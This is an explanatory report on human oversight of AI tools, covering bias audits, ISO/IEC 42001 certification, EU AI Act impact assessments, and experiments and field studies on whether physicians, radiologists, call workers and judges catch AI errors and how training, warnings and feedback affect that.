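An auditor can examine an AI tool, the organisation's system for managing it, or the people who use it. Each type of audit can miss problems that another would find, as the bank's hiring program illustrates.

| Subject of the audit | Evidence | A failure it could find | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool, as under Local Law 144 | Selection rates for each group | The program selects women at three-quarters of the men's rate | Recruiters approve every ranking without reading the CVs |
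| The management system, as under ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and interviews with staff | Nobody is responsible for investigating recruiters' complaints | The person responsible misses most of the faults |
| The people | Their decisions on cases with known answers | Recruiters accept most of the seeded errors | The program has a bias that the test cases don't include |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It must also decide what competence its staff need and keep evidence that they have it. The standard includes a list of controls, and the organisation must say which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

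An outside certification body first reviews the documents and checks that the organisation is ready, then gathers evidence that staff follow the system. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits every year. It may cover only some of a company's activities, so customers need to check its scope. Following a harmonised standard such as EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act, but this certification doesn't.

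This kind of audit comes closer to assessing human oversight than calculating an impact ratio does. A certification auditor might find that the bank has never told its recruiters whom to call about a fault. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum hit rate, and a training record can serve as evidence of competence, so certification could become the kind of ritual Power described.

Auditors can examine these subjects together. Lam and colleagues had carried out audits under Local Law 144 and considered a purely mathematical view of bias too narrow. Their paper, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), keeps the required analysis of selection rates and adds criteria on governance and risk assessment. An auditor working this way could report the bank's 0.75 and also ask who received the figure and what that person did about it. The law's calculations are a minimum, so auditors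 can add such questions without an amendment. But employers have little reason to pay for them if a cheaper audit also satisfies the law.

Even a narrow audit creates a record that people outside the company can examine, and these records have helped outsiders find failures that the auditors and the city missed. Without the published reports, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have discovered the random test data, and the state auditors would have had no reviews to repeat. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for the reports, because the city keeps no public collection of them and some companies replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit audits to a central public archive, keep earlier versions online and use a format that computers can read.

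Other states regulate hiring tools differently. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices to applicants but no bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims, which gives employers a reason to test. But if judges accept a test without examining its quality, as many did with anti-discrimination policies, an audit based on random scores could help an employer win. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

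### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer predicts what effects its own use of the system might have, unlike in a bias audit, where an outsider measures what a tool has already done.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires assessments from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private bank would therefore have to assess its credit model but probably not its hiring program, even though both are high-risk.

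The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, how people will oversee it, who could be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements. Writing this plan could expose a weakness, such as a bank realising that a customer wrongly refused a loan has nobody to contact, or that its credit reviewers can't suspend the model at weekends.

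The assessment can also go out of date. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the duty applies to the first use of the system, and in similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it thinks something has changed. A bank that hasn't noticed its model drifting would have no reason to update it. As in New York, the organisation itself decides whether anything has happened to trigger its duty.

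*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active public participation. People affected by a system may know of harms that its deployer hasn't considered. A family that shares one phone, for example, might point out that a benefits system treats their separate applications as fraud. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has called for clear and consistent guidance on the assessments.

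On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the template as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27 of the AI Act, with a notice explaining who must complete it and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the duty to carry out assessments starts on 2 December 2027. Deployers will then have to use the final template and send the results to their market surveillance authority, so regulators will receive comparable documents without having to search hundreds of websites.

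A common form could make weak assessments easier to spot, because a regulator could compare 50 banks' answers about the same kind of credit model. It could also encourage banks to copy one another's answers, particularly once the Commission turns the template into an online tool. The Commission is recruiting deployers to test the draft on their own systems before it is final. The trial can show whether they understand the questions and how long the answers take. To find out whether the assessments identify failures, regulators would have to compare the harms deployers predicted with later complaints and incidents.

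## Can overseers detect AI errors, and does training help?

Experiments can measure how many wrong AI outputs people catch, how many correct ones they reject, and whether training changes either number, because the researchers decide in advance which outputs are wrong. Most audits and assessments leave out these measurements.

### Why people miss rare errors

In signal detection theory, every AI output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. A recruiter may feel slightly uneasy about one ranking and be sure that another is absurd. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but a good ranking can look odd and a bad one can look normal. The overseer rejects an output when the evidence passes a threshold.

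Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart the wrong and correct outputs appear to the overseer. The usual measure of response bias gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, as before. A positive c means that the overseer needs strong evidence before rejecting an output. The bank employee who caught 80% of the wrong outputs and rejected 10% of the correct ones has a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2, which indicates a slight reluctance to reject outputs.

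Langer and colleagues separate sensitivity from threshold because the task, the system and the person can affect either. A clearer display might raise a recruiter's sensitivity to errors. A manager who complains about every override would probably raise the recruiter's threshold for overriding without making errors harder to see.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. An overseer who wants to keep the total cost down should reject an output if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

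β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and p is the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose the bank employee's sensitivity stays at 2.1 and both mistakes cost the same. The best threshold then gives these results:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.06% |

The employee can tell wrong outputs from correct ones equally well in the first and last rows. But when errors are rare, most odd-looking outputs are fine, so an employee who only wants to minimise mistakes should let most of them through. If a missed error costs the bank 19 times as much as a needless rejection, the best threshold at a 5% error rate is the one in the first row. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch rare errors therefore has to make clear to them how much a miss matters, and accept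 more false alarms.

People do shift their thresholds in this way. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose sharply (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13). Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

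The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. The experiments also had people search images rather than check an AI system's work, so the figure could differ for a recruiter reading CVs.

Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem to if all of them have high thresholds. Suppose three people check each output independently and the majority decides. If each catches a share h of the errors, the group catches

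h³ + 3h²(1 − h)

If three reviewers err independently and the majority decides, an 80% hit rate rises to 90%, but a 40% hit rate falls to 35%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this pattern among students who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Letting any one of three reviewers reject an output would raise a 40% hit rate to 78%, but would also increase false alarms.

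### Do physicians notice when an AI system gets worse?

In a randomised trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

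In the last block, the system's answer was always wrong. The physicians did not simply copy it, since they gave the right answer in about six cases out of ten, but they still failed in the rest. In the first block, they made the opposite mistake and rejected at least a tenth of the system's correct answers, since it was right 90% of the time and they were right only 81% of the time.

They were much worse at noticing that the system itself was failing. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without being asked that it had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. An overseer can reject several bad outputs without concluding that anything has changed. This matters under the AI Act because a deployer's duty to suspend a risky system applies only once someone has a reason for concern.

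One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI system's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's suggestion. It did not improve performance. In the last block, where the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The mismatch may have led physicians to a wrong first judgment, which a wrong AI answer then seemed to confirm.

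The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were trainees, and real AI systems seldom fail so abruptly. It included only 48 people, so the estimated gap between the two groups is imprecise. The paper presents its results as initial evidence. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice, so a slow decline over several months could be even harder to spot.

Physicians may miss an AI system's errors even when they get feedback on what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half of these patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision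 whether the patient had recovered, so they had the evidence to discover that the labels were meaningless.

The physicians still gave the drug more often to the patients labelled highly sensitive. The study's lead author told DHInsights (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026) that they judged the drug highly effective for those patients and moderately effective for the others. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

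Following the labels makes the error harder to detect. Suppose a physician treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 14 of the 30 others. On average, 18 patients recover in the first group and 13 in the second. The labels seem right only because the physician treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

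The physicians who rated the AI system as unreliable followed its labels about as closely as those who trusted it. However, the task gave them only a label and an outcome for each patient. In practice, doctors can also draw on patient histories, test results and colleagues, which may give them earlier reasons for doubt.

Earlier studies found that medical expertise gives limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays less accurately when they received inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how people use advice from any source.

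### Unfair outputs, and whether people improve on the AI

Discrimination can be harder to detect than a wrong diagnosis, because a single case may contain almost no sign of it. A recruiter who sees one woman ranked below one man can't tell from that ranking whether the program treats women unfairly. Langer and colleagues add that an overseer has to choose a standard of fairness before any result can count as unfair.

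*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected those decisions.

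In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So they may have lacked the motive to correct some unfair recommendations as well as the ability to recognise them, and a course on how AI works would help only with the ability. In this experiment, choosing a fairer system did more good than having a professional oversee an unfair one.

An overseer can catch some errors and still make the results worse overall by rejecting too many correct outputs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (standardised effect −0.23). Combining the two improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but worsened them when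 the AI alone outperformed people.

That average covers many tasks and old AI systems, so it doesn't predict the result for any particular hospital. Vinas and colleagues cite medical studies in which people and AI together beat either alone, but note that such results usually come from AI with low error rates. In the heart-sound trial, physicians did worse than the system while it was reliable and better than it once it had failed, which is some argument for keeping them involved. But a hospital needs physicians to know whether the system has failed, and most of those in the trial did not.

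### What AI literacy training achieves

The AI Act requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but a course can improve AI literacy without helping anyone catch errors. People who learn that language models invent facts, and score well in a quiz on it, may still check no more carefully than before, or may check more carefully but not recognise the errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent across studies.

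*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep an independent judgment. They then diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT.

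Half of the physicians received error-free advice on all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the faulty advice lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points.

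Twenty hours is far more training than most employers are likely to offer, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a short online course will produce competent overseers. But AI-Rx goes too far in concluding that better education isn't the solution. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial couldn't measure how much it had helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 40. To find out, researchers would have to compare how trained and untrained physicians respond to faulty advice.

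A test of a course also has to include correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test which counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. Suppose recruiters catch 60% of wrong rankings before a course and 80% afterwards, but the share of correct rankings they reject also rises from 5% to 15%. Their d′, which measures how well they tell wrong rankings from correct ones, is about 1.9 both times, so they have only become more willing to reject rankings.

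That change may still be worthwhile if wrong rankings do much more harm than needless checks. But a bank that reported only the rise from 60% to 80% would present a change in attitude as a gain in skill. A small test can also mislead, because the formula for d′ gives infinity if a recruiter catches all five errors. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

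People can also get better at detecting AI errors without understanding the system any better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI system performs. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve participants' decisions. They made better decisions when shown how well it had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, but they did not report understanding it any better.

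This makes sense, because an overall accuracy of 95% doesn't help a radiologist decide about a particular scan. The radiologist would be helped more by knowing that the program has been wrong on a third of scans blurred by movement. The finding also suggests that a quiz about AI would be a poor way to choose overseers, since decisions in the study improved without any reported gain in understanding.

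### Warnings, explanations and judging first

Warning people about AI errors takes much less time than a 20-hour course. *Check the Box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some read only general information. Those who read about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not.

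People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants. This is encouraging for employers because a single warning changed what participants did in a task very like a recruiter's. But the study measured behaviour soon after people had read the warning. A recruiter who sees it every morning may stop reading it, especially if the rankings are usually good.

The result on responsibility is surprising because an older experiment suggested the opposite. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Expecting to explain a decision to someone may have more effect than reading that one is responsible for it.

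Explanations are supposed to help overseers see why an output is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested them on 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

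The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, they highlighted irrelevant regions, which could have alerted the clinicians but mostly did not. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations in other tasks made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation is probably most useful when it makes the answer easy to check. For example, a recruiter who is told that a CV lacks a required licence can quickly confirm it, but a clinician has nothing to check a heat map of an X-ray against.

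Cognitive forcing has a better record than the heart-sound trial alone suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions with 199 people, including one in which participants made a decision before seeing the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

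The two results are compatible, because a first judgment helps only if the person can make a good one. A radiologist who can read the scan unaided gains an independent check on the program, but one who struggles with the case ends up with a guess to defend. A hospital could therefore find that requiring a first judgment helps its senior radiologists but not its trainees.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since turned from training to how physicians receive AI advice. Their 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a behavioural nudge, a prompt that steers people's choices without removing any options. The nudge is meant to make physicians examine advice more closely when it is less likely to be accurate. Because all the physicians have had AI training, the trial can show what a nudge adds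 to training, but not whether it could replace it.

### Practice on known errors

Training looks more promising when people experience failures than when they are only told about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but they still didn't check everything they should have. The study was small, and more checking doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, but the people who followed a wrong diagnosis were those who had checked least.

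Practice can also offset the tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Detection rose only when they inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each trial whether they had been right. False alarms rose too, which suggests that the bursts made people more willing to report a target without making them better at seeing one.

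The kind of feedback people get matters. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback on every case makes the problem worse when targets are rare, because most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. A bank that told its recruiters the result of every check might therefore train them to approve rankings. Feedback on a separate set of cases, in which errors are common, reduces the problem.

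Epping and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory with 290 people who used an app to label medical images for prize money. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. One in three of all the images already had a known answer, and users got feedback on those. Users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when the feedback images were also 20% cancerous. Those whose feedback images were half cancerous missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

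The researchers achieved a larger gain by asking users for a probability instead of yes or no, and using images with known answers to correct for the users' habit of setting it too low. After this correction, the average of nine users' answers missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. Nine yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. An employer could copy this method only where it has cases with known answers and can get several opinions on each decision.

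Catch trials are cases with known answers placed among the images to be screened. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people screen each image. A hospital where two radiologists already read every mammogram might gain little from adding catch trials.

Vinas argues that training in critical thinking can help with errors like those in the drug experiments, because it has reduced people's tendency to see causes where there are none. Such training would teach people to compare patients who had the drug with patients who did not, which the physicians failed to do. This skill is different from knowing how a language model works, and a company that counts only hours of AI literacy training would not know whether its course taught it.

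The forced-error mode that Spain's AI supervisor recommends resembles the training with the best evidence here. But a session with many errors may lower people's threshold for flagging them only temporarily. In Wolfe's experiments, the effect lasted into the next blocks of trials, a much shorter time than the months between most training days.

### Losing skill through reliance

Overseers also need to keep the skills that let them recognise a wrong answer. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes deskilling as a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task independently after long reliance on automation. Its example is a radiologist who slowly gets worse at reading images without a program. People also remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, so a doctor who only edits AI-written notes may remember less about the patient.

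Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of deskilling in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

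The study compared 795 examinations with 648 later ones, and did not assign patients or doctors at random. The centres may have been busier in the second period, or may have kept the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, in which case a change of routine could restore their performance faster than retraining.

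People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% in a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to oversee an AI programmer. However, those who asked the assistant about concepts did better than those who let it write the code.

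A company can test for this loss of skill by having staff do some cases without AI and comparing the results over time, but the patients or customers in those cases go without any benefit the AI offers. AI literacy courses are unlikely to slow the loss, since they teach people about the tool and not how to read a colonoscopy or a credit file.

### The duty to "remain aware" of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should bear it. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, time pressure, training and the social environment, which also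 contribute to automation bias.

They find a partial remedy in Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. They consider it plausible, though not certain, that "necessary" competence includes awareness of automation bias, since lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name. Deployers would then share the duty to address the causes they control.

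Laux and Ruschemeier also expect many providers to treat the duty as a requirement to notify, and so to add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. They reject the defence that the Act only requires providers to "enable" awareness, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an untested warning may achieve nothing. On their reading, providers and deployers must take measures to reduce the bias itself if awareness proves insufficient.

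Qazi's first trial supports the premise of that argument, since faulty advice misled some physicians even though they had learned to look for errors. But experiments have not yet identified a dependable measure that regulators could require instead of awareness. Asking people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance in one experiment but not in another, and practice on known errors often increases false alarms. A regulator who accepted this reading would therefore find it easier to show that a warning was inadequate than to specify an adequate measure.

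Proving a breach would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision can't show that an overseer was biased, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. Re-enacting the overseer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer had learned about automation bias and check the timestamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

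In some cases nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring program that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, but the provider has promised that no group's rate will fall below 80% of the highest. The recruiter's employer may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. If the recruiter accepts the shortlist, an inspector can't call that automation bias without first deciding whether the shortlist was wrong.

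The Act may also make overseers too distrustful of AI. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program even when it is more accurate than a person. Providers might therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too much. Physicians in the heart-sound trial did reject some correct answers while the system was working well, and in a hospital such mistakes also harm patients. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's wording may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to protect human autonomy.

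Their objection to the Act's exemptions may matter more in practice. A system used for hiring or credit can fall outside the high-risk category if it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for this exemption. Automation bias can make the review less independent than it looks, but the duty to address that bias doesn't apply to a system that is exempt because of the review.

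Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies would have to update their methods as the evidence changes. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best method, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They suggest that psychologists could instead verify a checklist of known causes and remedies. The checklist could include workload, which Article 14 doesn't mention and which a bank could change without buying a new system.

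## What do overseers do in real workplaces?

Hospitals and welfare offices seldom know which AI outputs are wrong, so the figure they usually have is the override rate.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

Reviewers override an output either because it is wrong and they catch it, or because it is right and they reject it by mistake. If e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

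override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

Suppose three hospitals use scan-reading programs of different quality, and radiologists at each override about 2% of the outputs.

| Hospital | AI error rate (e) | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Errors let through per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 90% | 20 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 50% | 900 |
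| C | 20% | 9% | 0.25% | 2.0% | 90% | 1,820 |

An auditor could tell hospital A from hospital B by having experts recheck the overrides, since half of B's are mistakes. But the same check would make A and C look equally good, although C's radiologists miss 91% of the program's errors. To find the missed errors, the experts would also have to recheck a sample of the outputs the radiologists accepted.

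### Radiologists looking for blood clots

Northwell Health, an American hospital system, examined 32,501 chest scans that both its radiologists and an AI program had checked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the radiologists and the program disagreed on 2.2% of the scans, or about 715. Chest specialists re-read those scans and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases. The rate was 85.6% when the radiologist had dismissed the program's alarm and 89.8% when the radiologist had reported a clot the program had not flagged.

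The overrides therefore did much more good than harm, with roughly 630 corrections and 80 mistakes. Without the radiologists, the program would have missed 15% of the confirmed clots. But the specialists re-read only the disagreements, so the study's estimate that radiologists working with the program found 99.2% of clots leaves out any clots that both missed.

Overriding the AI isn't always the better choice. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients with the output of a clot-detection program. They disagreed about 95 patients. Experts re-read those scans and found that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the program 23. Most of the radiologists' misses were in very small arteries. In these disagreements, a radiologist at that hospital who stuck to the original report would usually have been wrong.

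Other programs need far more correction. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, 84% of one program's outputs disagreed wholly or partly with radiologists' checked reports, even though American regulators had cleared it for sale. A hospital that overrode only 2% of that program's outputs would have a serious problem.

A change in the override rate over time is also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced a clot-detection program. The radiologists rejected 30% of the program's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned which alarms to trust, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring. But about 90% of the scans showed no clot, so even a real change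 in how well radiologists caught clots might barely affect the overall death rate.

In the same study, radiologists with similar override rates differed in how often they checked the evidence behind an alarm. The software recorded how often they moved the cursor over the image that had triggered it. Those who did so least (for 8% of alarms) and those who did so most (45%) both rejected about 19% of alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group may have bypassed the program and relied on their own reading, while the second looked closely at its evidence and found reasons to reject it.

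Five years after the program was introduced, some radiologists still rejected half of its alarms, while others accepted nearly all of them. Part of this variation may be chance, because a typical radiologist in the study read only about five of these scans a month and the program flagged about one in ten.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial can avoid the problem of shared misses by waiting to see which patients turn out to be ill. Gommers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each of the highest-scoring mammograms, and one read each of the others.

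Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The researchers could calculate these shares because they also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, including ones that both the radiologists and the program had missed. Cancers diagnosed between rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

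The trial is strong evidence that people and AI can do better together than people alone. It doesn't show how well the radiologists caught the program's errors, because it compared two complete ways of screening. The gain may have come mostly from the program flagging cancers that radiologists would have missed. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those most likely to show cancer, which is a better use of limited attention than having someone approve every output.

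### Call workers with faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will need to be removed from home, a worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

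A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong, for example by entering a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The fault allowed a rare test of oversight with real cases, since it would be unethical to give call workers false scores on purpose.

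The call workers used the program's scores but did not always follow them. They chose about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the program was introduced, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterwards. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the reports that had been scored too low and 15% of the others. The call workers had therefore identified families who needed help despite the misleading scores.

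They were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the program wrongly marked a report as one they had to investigate, they still investigated it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that mark. At lower scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates. The comparison is limited because the recalculated score, which the program should have displayed, may itself be wrong about a family.

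The workers corrected individual scores without discovering the fault behind them, much as most physicians in the heart-sound trial failed to notice that their AI system was getting worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the program had displayed the data used for each score. But the workers might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records.

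### Judges who override risk scores

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, often with advice from an algorithm. Their decisions to override it are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem by studying a large city where the court assigned cases to 62 judges roughly at random.

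They estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Matching the share separates a judge's skill from leniency, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the decision threshold.

The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. Overrides added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so the court could not have used its override figures to tell them apart.

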